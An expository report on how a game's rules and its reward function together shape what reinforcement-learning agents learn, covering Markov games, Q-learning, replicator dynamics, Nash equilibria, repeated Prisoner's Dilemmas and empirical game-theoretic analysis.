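# How an environment's rules and its reward function together shape what learning agents do in simple games

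## What counts as a rule and what counts as a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers often train agents on simple games because a computer can play them millions of times and the winner is easy to identify. When several agents learn in the same game, each is part of the environment the others must adapt to. Reinforcement learning then overlaps with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

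The designer of a simple game controls its rules and its reward function. The rules determine which moves exist, what each player sees, and what each move leads to. The reward function determines how much each event is worth to each agent. In chess, the way a knight moves is a rule, and counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1 is a reward function. A designer could keep the rules of chess but give 1 for a loss instead, and end up with agents that try to lose their pieces quickly. The way the agents learn also affects what they do, sometimes as much as the rules and the reward function.

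Rules and rewards are easier to confuse in the software researchers use to train agents than in chess, because one program usually computes both and a single list of settings controls them. It therefore helps to define both terms exactly first.

### The pieces of a Markov game

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953. Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* brought it into machine learning. Its example, a simplified two-player version of soccer on a four-by-five grid, clearly shows every part of the definition.

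| Piece | What it fixes | In the soccer game | Rule or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the game can be in | Where the two players stand and who has the ball | Rule |
| Starting distribution | How play begins | Set squares, with the ball going to either player at random | Rule |
| Observations | What each player sees of the state | Everything | Rule |
| Actions | What each player can do | Step in one of four directions, or stand | Rule |
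| Transition function | How likely each next state is, given the present state and everyone's actions | The two moves take effect in random order; a player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other has the ball | Rule |
| Reward functions | One number per player for each step | 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding | Reward |
| Discount factor | How much a reward shrinks for each step of delay | 0.9 | Reward, with a complication |

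The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, put these pieces together in a way that shows where the rules stop and the reward begins. Call a full record of states, observations and actions a course of play, $h$, and write $\pi$ for the strategies of all the players. The probability of a course of play is

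$$\Pr(h\mid\pi)=\mu(s_0)\,O(o_0\mid s_0)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_\tau\mid o_0,\dots,o_\tau)\,T(s_{\tau+1}\mid s_\tau,a_\tau)\,O(o_{\tau+1}\mid a_\tau,s_{\tau+1})$$

where $\mu$ is the starting distribution, $O$ the observation function and $T$ the transition function. What that course of play is worth to player $i$, its return, is

$$u_i(h)=\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}R_i(s_\tau,a_\tau,s_{\tau+1})$$

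where $R_i$ is the player's reward function and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Multiply the two, add up over all courses of play, and the result is the player's expected return, $U_i(\pi)$. No reward appears anywhere in the first formula. The transition and observation functions appear nowhere in the second.

Game theorists make the same distinction, between a game form and its payoffs. A game form maps the players' choices to outcomes without specifying how much anyone likes them. An electoral system is a game form because it turns ballots into a winner, whatever the voters' preferences. Adding payoffs to the outcomes turns the game form into a game. The first formula above belongs to the game form and the second to the payoffs.

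The vocabulary of reinforcement learning slightly obscures the distinction between rules and rewards. Its "environment" usually means the whole game, including the rewards, and Albrecht and colleagues list "environment" and "game" as synonyms in their dictionary of reinforcement learning and game theory terms. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first shows the agent computing its own reward by comparing its situation with a goal, then a few pages later shows the environment sending the reward. The reward function is distinct from the rules in both cases.

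### Best replies and equilibria

A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can observe. A best reply is a strategy that earns the highest expected return when the other players' strategies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

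The smallest games that illustrate these ideas have one state, two players and two actions. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the three standard ones, with the payoffs below. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| Game | Row player | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
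| | defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| | defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| | defects | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating against a defector, and T for defecting against a cooperator. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Defecting earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is the best reply to either move. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would earn more, 3 each, by cooperating.

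In the Stag Hunt, the best reply is to copy the partner, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In Chicken, the best reply is to do the opposite, so there are two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. With these numbers, both games also have an equilibrium in which each player chooses by tossing a fair coin and has an expected payoff of 2.

Leibo and colleagues classify three games by players' motives for defecting. A player may defect out of greed, when defecting against a cooperator yields more than mutual cooperation (T > R), or out of fear, when mutual defection yields more than cooperating with a defector (P > S). The Stag Hunt has only fear, Chicken has only greed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

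### How the agents learn

A game theorist working out an equilibrium already knows the payoffs, but a learning agent normally starts with much less information. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the usual assumption is that the agent knows neither the transition function nor the reward functions, including its own, and learns about them only through the states and rewards it encounters.

Q-learning, one of the two main families of method here, keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each step, having received reward $r$ and landed in state $s'$, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

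$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

Suppose the current estimate is 0, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the estimate rises to 0.55. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another was better, so it has to explore. Agents commonly act at random with some small probability $\epsilon$ and greedily otherwise. Leibo and colleagues started their agents with $\epsilon$ at 1 and lowered it to 0.1. For a single agent in an environment that doesn't change, the estimates converge to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

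Policy-gradient methods adjust the strategy itself. The strategy has parameters $\theta$, and after a stretch of play with return $G$ the agent changes them so as to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to how large the return was:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Suppose a player cooperates half the time, with the probability set by a single logistic parameter. If it cooperates, gets a return of 4, and learns at a rate of 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.2 and the probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. Actions with poor returns get smaller increases, so over many rounds the better action becomes more likely. The method explores without any added mechanism because its strategy consists of probabilities from the start. It can also learn a strategy that mixes actions, whereas plain Q-learning settles on one action per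 state. Settling on one action can be a serious handicap. Littman points out that in his soccer game a clever defender can block any predictable attack forever.

Both methods were designed for a single agent in an environment whose behavior stays fixed. An independent learner uses such a method among other learners, trying to improve its own reward and treating the others as part of its environment. As the others learn, that environment keeps changing, so the convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies. Littman says that training two Q-learners against each other has no mathematical justification, but that it seemed to work in his case.

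### A test, and some cases that strain it

There is no agreed test for telling a rule from a reward. The working test below is this report's own and follows directly from the two formulas above.

With every player's strategy held fixed, a change to the game counts as a rule change if it alters how likely some course of play is, and as a reward change if it alters only the numbers attached to courses of play.

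"Fixed strategies" here means any strategies, including those that use an action the change has just added. Otherwise, adding a move would not count as a change, because the old strategies never use it. A course of play includes what the players observe but not the rewards. Murphy includes rewards in the record of play, which is harmless for his purposes, but under that convention every change of reward would count as a change of rules. If a score is displayed during play and strategies can respond to it, the display is an observation, so adding or removing it changes the rules. Many changes affect both rules and rewards. For example, adding a new kind of fruit worth two points changes the rules by adding an object and changes the reward function by giving that object a value.

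A penalty for each step is clearly part of the reward, even if the designer's only reason for including it is to change how the agent walks after training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent gets 50 points for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 1 point for every move and none for standing still. If the penalty for moving were doubled, an agent with a fixed strategy would still walk the same paths with the same probabilities, so the penalty belongs to the reward. A fuel limit would instead be a rule. If each move burned fuel and an empty tank stranded the agent, long walks would be impossible whatever the reward.

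A time limit is a rule too, because it makes long walks impossible. In this gridworld, play stops after three steps. Whether the agent can see a clock is another rule, because a clock changes what the agent observes. Pardo and colleagues use a game with two states to show that a clock can change which behaviour is best. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state is a trap that gives a reward of -1 for every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that has no clock and must settle on one action for the first state can do no better than always stay. Similarly, when the same players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may behave differently as the last round approaches if they know which round it is.

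Sometimes, though, the time limit is only a training convenience. The designer wants an agent that can carry on indefinitely, but cuts play into short episodes to give it varied experience. The limit is then not part of the intended game, so the agent should treat the cut as an interruption and estimate what would have come next. Pardo and colleagues trained three Q-learners on the gridworld with identical rewards. The agent that saw the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stood still. The one that treated the cut as an interruption headed for the corner worth 50. The third couldn't see the remaining time and treated the cut as a real ending. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.

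The third agent wastes moves because of its learning method, not because of the rules or the reward. The best strategy for this gridworld doesn't require a clock, since the agent's position is enough. But away from the goals, two updates in three bootstrap from a neighbouring square, as if play were going to continue. As a result, value spreads outwards from the corners. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, a square four moves from the large prize ends up with a value of about 12, even though no agent can reach the prize from there in three steps. They note that REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that waits for the complete return instead of bootstrapping, avoids this problem.

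The discount factor in the table above can be read as part of the reward or as a rule. It can be a weight, so that a reward $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma^t$ as much, or it can mean that the game has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step. Every strategy has the same expected return on both readings, so a reward-maximising agent would choose the same strategy either way. By the test, though, the weight is part of the reward because it doesn't change how likely long courses of play are, while a real chance of ending is a rule because it makes them rarer. Littman in effect used both: he trained his soccer players with a discount factor of 0.9, then evaluated them in matches where each step had a one in ten chance of ending in a draw. In those matches, a goalless game had only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting more than twenty steps.

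Sources disagree about where the discount factor belongs. Littman lists it among the things that the environment supplies. Albrecht and colleagues insist that it is part of the learning objective, and give the example of a rover that receives a reward of 10 for taking samples back to its base. The direct route down a steep slope gives even odds of arriving or crashing, and a crash has a reward of −10, so the slope is worth 0 on average. A detour takes two extra days, each with a reward of −1, and carries some risk of getting stuck. At a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 4.1, so the rover should take it. At 0.5, the detour is worth −0.03, so the best strategy switches to the slope, even though nothing on the planet has changed. That is a good reason to count the discount factor as part of the reward, except where play really does stop at random.

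In Wolfpack, a hunting game built by Leibo and colleagues, a distance on the map is part of the reward rather than the rules. Two wolves chase a prey across a grid. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, and a catch with both wolves in range earns more than a catch by one. If the designer widens the radius while the wolves' strategies stay fixed, the wolves take the same steps and touch the prey at the same moment. The only difference is that a wolf farther away now receives a reward. Wolves trained with a wider radius hunted together more because this change in the reward affected what they learned.

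In Gathering, an apple-collecting game in the same paper, a player drops out for a set number of frames after a rival hits them twice with a beam, and nobody gets any reward for the hit. Lengthening the absence changes the rules, since it keeps the player off the board for longer whatever strategies the players use. Leibo and colleagues vary both the radius and the length of the absence as parameters of the environment, which is ordinary usage but groups a reward with a rule.

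Whether an auction's payment rule counts as a rule or as part of the reward depends on how one defines the outcome. If two bidders submit sealed bids of 6 and 4, and the item is worth 10 to the higher bidder, that bidder gains 4 when winners pay their own bid and 6 when they pay the second-highest bid. Economists normally define an auction's outcome as the winner and the payments. Under that definition, the same bids lead to different outcomes, so the payment rule is a rule. A programmer simulating a single auction may instead record only who got the item and subtract the price inside the reward function, so that the same change affects only the reward. Either definition works if used consistently. If bidders carry a budget from one auction to the next, the payment rule is a rule under both definitions, because what bidders pay in one auction limits what they can bid in the next.

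### One game form, three games

An invented example shows how much the reward function can do on its own. Two foragers under an apple tree each choose to share or to grab. If both share, they get three apples each. If one grabs and the other shares, the grabber gets four and the other gets none. If both grab, they ruin most of the fruit in the scuffle and get one each. These rules are the whole game form, which doesn't specify whether either forager wants apples.

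Now attach three different reward functions to it.

| What happens (apples for row, column) | Own apples | Own apples, minus half of any lead over the other | Both players' apples together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share (3, 3) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Row shares, column grabs (0, 4) | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Row grabs, column shares (4, 0) | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Both grab (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

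Agents that count only their own apples are in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, and grabbing is the best reply whether the other agent shares or grabs. Agents that dislike being ahead are in a Stag Hunt. Grabbing from a sharer now earns 2, less than the 3 from sharing, but sharing with a grabber still earns 0, less than the 1 from grabbing. Each agent therefore does best to copy the other, and there are two equilibria, one where both share and one where both grab. Any deduction above a quarter of the lead, not just the half used here, makes sharing the best reply to sharing. Agents rewarded for the total are in a game of common interest, in which every outcome is worth the same to both players. Sharing earns 6 rather than 4 against a sharer and 4 rather than 2 against a grabber, so the only equilibrium is for both to share.

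The test confirms that only the reward has changed. If each forager chooses by tossing a fair coin, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time under all three reward functions. Only the average return differs: 2 in the first game, 1.5 in the second, and 4 in the third.

### Is the distinction only bookkeeping?

One objection to separating rules from rewards is that a payoff table combines their effects into one number per player in each cell. Suppose a guard under the apple tree catches a lone grabber half the time and splits the six apples evenly. The foragers still count only their own apples, as in the first game. A lone grabber now expects 3.5 and the forager who shared expects 1.5, while each forager still gets 3 if both share and 1 if both grab. This game is Chicken, because grabbing is the best reply to sharing and sharing is the best reply to grabbing. Adding the guard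 changes the rules, but a designer could produce the same table by changing the reward instead, with no guard and no apples redistributed, and paying 3.5 to a lone grabber and 1.5 to the forager who shared. Both versions have the same best replies and equilibria.

The reward function can include part of the rules even before anyone draws up a table. Many authors write the reward as a function of only the state and the action, leaving out the next state. Albrecht and colleagues show that this loses nothing, since the reward can be averaged over the possible next states, but that average depends on the transition function. In the rover example, the step down the slope is worth 0 in this shorter form, because the rover is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10. If the slope is made safer, so that the rover arrives four times in five, the reward for the step becomes 6, although a safe arrival is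 still worth 10 and a crash is still worth -10.

For a single choice between two buttons, the sceptic is close to right. A learner that averages over enough rounds reaches the same estimates with the guard as with the altered rewards. The only difference is noise, because with the guard a lone grab earns sometimes 3 and sometimes 4 instead of always 3.5.

The objection is much weaker when "cooperate" and "defect" are long sequences of moves that an agent has to learn, rather than single actions. Leibo and colleagues measured payoff tables for Gathering and Wolfpack by playing trained strategies against each other, and found Prisoner's Dilemmas in both. They argue that agents can nevertheless learn to behave differently in the two games, because cooperating and defecting are not equally hard to learn. Defecting in Gathering means hitting a moving rival with a beam, which is harder than picking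 apples peacefully, since that hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination with a partner. A payoff table omits these differences in difficulty, since it lists only what each strategy earns once an agent has learned it. Only training runs can show whether the differences are large enough to change what agents end up doing.

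## How game theory predicts what a learner will do

Because training takes time, designers often want to predict how agents will end up behaving. They usually predict a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who knows the payoffs can look for one without training agents. But an equilibrium is defined without reference to learning, so designers also need a reason to expect that learners will reach one.

### From learning to equilibrium

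The argument has three premises:

- Each learner's strategy eventually stops changing.
- Each learner has explored enough to know what its alternatives would earn against the others' final strategies.
- The game on paper has the same rules and rewards as the game in training.

When learners explore, move towards higher reward and eventually settle on fixed strategies, those strategies form an equilibrium of the game the designer analysed, because each is a best reply to the rest. If one learner's strategy were not a best reply, some alternative would earn more against the others' fixed strategies. The learner would have found that alternative through exploration and would still be moving towards it, so it would not have settled.

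This argument doesn't require players to reason about each other. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey of the economic theory, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out that reasoning alone wouldn't guarantee an equilibrium, because players who are rational, and who know that the others are too, can still expect different equilibria. In laboratory experiments, people's play is often much closer to equilibrium after several rounds than in the first, which suggests that much of the movement toward equilibrium comes from experience.

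The assumption that learners settle holds for each learner once the others have stopped changing, because that learner then faces a fixed environment, where Q-learning converges under the conditions given earlier. But the others may never stop changing. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019) derived equations for the average course of Q-learning and two related methods, and applied them to two small games, each with two players, two actions and two states. Some runs reached a fixed point, while others cycled or became chaotic. A shrinking learning rate can also make learners look settled when they are only changing very slowly.

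Learners that don't explore can miss the equilibrium even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two Q-learners that never explore and count only the present round's reward might start with an estimate of 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Both cooperate and receive 3, so the estimate for cooperating climbs towards 3, while the estimate for defecting stays at 0. They cooperate for ever, and this stable state isn't an equilibrium because either would get 4 by defecting.

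*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a closely related trap, in which players are wrong about their opponents rather than about their own payoffs. Each player's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Players may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently, but they never see the evidence that would correct them. Fudenberg and Levine (2008) add that players escape only if they experiment enough with the actions they have been avoiding.

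How much an agent needs to explore depends on how many steps the alternative strategy takes. An agent with two actions that acts at random a tenth of the time takes its less favoured action on 5 per cent of steps. It will quickly find a better strategy that differs from its current one on a single step. If the better strategy earns a reward only after ten less favoured actions in a row, each attempt has about a one in ten trillion chance of success. Some learners in auctions and pricing games, discussed later, stop short of equilibrium because they explored too little.

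A learner can also try an alternative and still misjudge its value. The gridworld agent explored, but it settled on the wrong estimates because it treated an unseen time limit as a real ending. Agents that learn with neural networks can instead get stuck on a strategy that no small adjustment improves, even though a large one would. In both cases, the learner has settled on a strategy that isn't a best reply.

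The designer can at least check whether the game on paper matches the one in training, but it is easy to make mistakes. For example, a designer might analyse a single round when the agents play many and remember them, or assume that agents can count the steps when they have no way to track them.

### The replicator equation

To see whether learners settle, and where, one needs a model of how they change. The simplest comes from biology, where the replicator equation describes how the share of each type in a population grows or shrinks with its reproductive success. With two actions, let $x$ be the probability of the first, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be what the two actions earn on average at the moment. Then

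$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(u_1-u_2)$$

The action that currently earns more becomes more likely, and the change is fastest when the learner is using both actions about equally.

The link to reinforcement learning goes through Cross learning, a very simple rule from 1973. It requires rewards between 0 and 1. After receiving reward $r$, the learner moves the probability of the action it just took a fraction $r$ of the way towards 1. So if it took the first action, $x$ rises by $r(1-x)$, and if it took the second, $x$ falls by $rx$. The first case happens with probability $x$ and the second with probability $1-x$, which makes the expected change

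$$x\cdot u_1(1-x)-(1-x)\cdot u_2x=x(1-x)(u_1-u_2)$$

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin proved a theorem that makes the resemblance precise. According to Norman's statement of it in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (2023), as the learning steps shrink towards zero, the learners' strategies at any given finite time converge in probability to the solution of the replicator equation. The theorem doesn't cover what a learner with fixed-size steps does as time goes to infinity.

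Exploration can also fail because the factor $x(1-x)$ is 0 when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. In either case $x$ never changes, however much the unused action would earn. Two Cross learners that start certain to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma will therefore always cooperate. Norman avoids this by assuming that every strategy starts with positive probability.

Other learning methods lead to variants of the replicator equation. The policy-gradient learner described earlier, with its single logistic parameter, moves in the same direction on average, but with the factor squared, so it learns more slowly when an action's probability is near 0 or 1. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) surveys the results for Q-learners that choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much they explore.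 The equation for these learners has the replicator term plus a second term that pushes the strategy towards an even mix. Ordinary Q-learning follows this equation only roughly, because it updates only the value of the action it took, but a version that corrects for how often it takes each action follows it closely.

### Dominant actions

Game theory predicts most reliably that a learner will come to use a dominant action, one that is the best reply whatever the others do. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting against either move, so the replicator equation becomes $dx/dt=-x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the probability of cooperating. The partner's strategy does not appear in the equation, so the prediction holds even if the partner is still changing its strategy. Unless the learner starts out certain to cooperate, its probability of cooperating approaches zero.

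Cross learners need rewards between 0 and 1, so we divide the payoffs by 4. If two Cross learners play each other and each takes a thousandth of the full step, the replicator equation predicts that a learner that starts out cooperating 90 per cent of the time will need about 17,600 rounds to get down to 10 per cent. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with this step size in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs, and the learners followed the curves of the replicator equation to mutual defection.

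With constant exploration, learners stop short of always defecting. For a Q-learner with temperature $\tau$, the two terms in Bloembergen and colleagues' equation balance when the learner cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\tau})$, which is 27 per cent at a temperature of 1 and less than 1 per cent at 0.2.

Independent Q-learners may not learn to play an action even if it is dominant. Dominance compares two actions against the same move by the partner, but a Q-learner compares rewards it received at different times, when the partner may have moved differently. If two learners happen to cooperate together and defect together, each receives a reward of 3 after cooperating and 1 after defecting, so cooperating looks better. This can't happen under the replicator equation, which compares both actions against the partner's strategy at the same moment.

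### The minimax value and play that circles

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have no dominant action, but game theory still predicts definite payoffs. The highest payoff a player can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does, equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to. This is called the minimax value, and the player receives it in every equilibrium.

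In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher gets 1 if the sides are the same, and the other player gets 1 if they differ. The loser gets 0. The payoffs add up to 1, but subtracting a half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing any best reply. A player who tosses the coin expects a half whatever the opponent does, so the minimax value is a half. The only equilibrium is for both to toss.

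Learners can average the minimax value even if their play never settles. Fudenberg and Levine describe "universally consistent" learning rules, which in the long run earn at least as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's overall frequencies. Some action earns at least the minimax value against any frequencies, so if both players use such a rule, each must average at least that value. Neither can average more, because the payoffs have a fixed sum. The rule must involve chance, because an opponent who knew a deterministic rule could predict each move and win every round of matching pennies.

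Replicator play shows what not settling looks like. If $x$ is the matcher's probability of heads and $y$ the other player's, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

If the matcher starts by showing heads 80 per cent of the time and the other player 50 per cent, the other player does better with tails and shifts towards it. Once that player chooses tails more often than heads, the matcher shifts towards tails too. When the matcher is showing tails more than half the time, the other player turns back towards heads. The product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ stays constant, so the two probabilities follow a closed loop, each swinging between 20 and 80 per cent for ever.

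Their averages are nevertheless exactly at the equilibrium. Dividing the first equation by $x(1-x)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=2y-1$$

After one full loop, $x$ and its logarithm return to their starting values. The right-hand side must therefore average zero over the loop, so $y$ averages a half. The same steps applied to the second equation show that $x$ also averages a half. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves a general version of this result for a broad class of zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. Replicator play never settles in these games, but the average strategies and payoffs converge to those of the equilibrium.

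Boone and Piliouras (2019) proved in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that if a zero-sum game played within a population has no equilibrium that uses every action, replicator play moves to the boundary, where some actions have zero probability. Any action that no equilibrium uses dies out. The theory can thus predict which actions will disappear even when it can't predict what the learners will be doing at a particular moment.

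Whether play circles depends partly on the learning method. *Learning in quantum games* (2023) reports that, in ordinary games, play under a whole family of regularised methods circles in the same way as it does under the replicator equation.

*Learning in quantum games* defines this family of methods to include the replicator equation as a special case. Constant exploration pulls learners towards an even mix, which turns the loop into an inward spiral. Fudenberg and Levine report the same for learners that reply to the opponent's past frequencies with some randomness. In matching pennies, the play of these learners converges to the equilibrium itself. Large learning steps have the opposite effect. Learners that follow the equation in finite steps drift outwards, because a straight step along a closed, rounded loop ends slightly outside it.

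Averages can also hide how agents play from round to round. While the matcher is showing heads 80 per cent of the time, an opponent who noticed could win 80 per cent of rounds by showing tails. Fudenberg and Levine give a starker example, in which two players get 1 each if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Both use fictitious play, always choosing the best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. From certain starting beliefs, they switch actions in step. Each uses each action half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, but they choose the same action every round, so they get 0 instead of the half each that they would average in equilibrium.

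İşeri and Bayraktar (2026), in *The Learning Approach to Games*, argue that we shouldn't expect competitors' play to settle. In their example, a rock-paper-scissors tournament against ten opponents, a player who chooses at random can't be exploited but is unlikely to win, so a serious competitor will try to predict and mislead the others. This is a fair objection to the assumption that play settles, particularly for agents that model their opponents. But a player can still secure the minimax value by choosing at random, and the objection doesn't challenge the claim that if play does settle, it settles at an equilibrium.

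### One equilibrium or several

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a unique equilibrium predicts less about what learners will do. It is still the only point where well-informed learners could settle, but it no longer determines what they earn if they don't. Fudenberg and Levine report that fictitious play with some randomness converges in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is mixed. It does not converge in a three-player version of matching pennies, even though the only equilibrium is still for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability. In that game, the first player tries to match the second, the second tries to match the third, and the third tries to differ from the first.

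They also discuss an experiment with human players in a game whose equilibria are unstable under this kind of learning. Averaged over time and across players, play looked very close to equilibrium. A stable cycle could produce the same averages as settled play, so a designer can't tell from averages alone which has happened.

When a game has several equilibria, the argument from learning gives only a list of possible outcomes. In the Stag Hunt given earlier, cooperating has a payoff advantage of $2y-1$ over defecting, where $y$ is the partner's probability of cooperating. Two identical replicator learners end up cooperating if their initial probability of cooperating is above a half, and defecting if it is below a half. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on where the learners start. It can also depend on small details of the learning method. *Why Learning Doesnt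 Add Up* shows that even an arbitrarily small chance of using a different learning rule can move a population to a different equilibrium.

### What repetition and memory add

A designer can keep the payoffs fixed and still create new equilibria by changing the rules so that the same players meet repeatedly and remember what happened. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, memory lets a player make its future cooperation depend on its partner's present move. If players have no memory, they can't react to anything their partners do, so defecting in every round remains the best reply.

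The strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects for ever. Suppose that both players use it and discount future rewards by $\gamma$ per round. Cooperating for ever is worth

$$R+\gamma R+\gamma^2R+\dots=\frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

A player who defects gets T once. The partner then defects in every later round, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, for P each time. Defecting is therefore worth

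$$T+\frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}$$

Cooperating is at least as good when $R\geq(1-\gamma)T+\gamma P$, which rearranges to

$$\gamma\geq\frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3, where the numerator is the one-off gain from defecting. At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5. At 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25, so the player does better by defecting. Bloembergen and colleagues use a version of the game where T is 5, which raises the threshold to 1/2. Waiting to defect doesn't help, because the same comparison applies in every round. The punishment is credible because defecting forever is a best reply to a partner who does the same.

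Grim trigger is one example of a more general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player averages more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 1, because a player can guarantee at least 1 by always defecting. Both players could therefore cooperate throughout and average 3, or take turns exploiting each other and average 2. They could also alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which the same player is always exploited, which gives averages of 3.5 and 1.5. Defecting forever is still an equilibrium too. For patient players with memory, then, predicting that learners will reach an equilibrium rules out very little.

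A known last round removes most of the equilibria that repeated play allows. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Norman notes, however, that nearly the full range of equilibria returns in long games between players whose strategies are limited in complexity. Simple strategies may be unable to count the rounds, which working back from the end requires.

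Exploration is a problem for grim trigger. If two players each act at random a tenth of the time, each defects by accident in 5 per cent of rounds. The first accident comes after about ten rounds on average, and cooperation then ends permanently. A more forgiving strategy is to repeat the last move after a good payoff and switch after a bad one. After an accidental defection, the exploited player switches to defecting. Both players then defect and do badly, so both switch back and cooperation resumes.

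Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe Q-learners that sustain cooperation with a strategy of this kind. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for exploiting and −0.2 for being exploited, and the learners explored 1 per cent of the time. Cooperation was high when they learned slowly and had a high discount factor. Some cooperation survived when they learned slowly and had a low discount factor, and at other settings they defected. For these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 1/6, whatever the learning rate. Equilibrium analysis can therefore show that cooperation is possible in this game, but it can't explain why the speed of learning matters.

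### Games too large to solve

The full payoff table for a game like Gathering or Wolfpack is too large to write out, because it would need a row for every possible way of playing a whole episode. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method that replaces the full table with a small measured one. Researchers train or collect a handful of strategies of different kinds, play them against each other many times, and average the rewards for each combination. They then analyse the resulting empirical payoff matrix as if it were an ordinary game. An early application helped to explain why players in a 2003 trading competition fell into bouts of ruinous price cutting. Leibo and colleagues used this method to obtain their Prisoner's Dilemmas.

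The entries are noisy estimates. If each match ends in a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, an average over 100 matches has a typical error of about 0.1. That is too large to tell whether one strategy has an advantage of 0.05, and getting the sign wrong could make an equilibrium appear or disappear. Averaging over 10,000 matches reduces the error to about 0.01. The number of entries also grows quickly with the number of players. Ten strategies give 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five, or 2,002 if the five players are interchangeable and only the number using each strategy matters.

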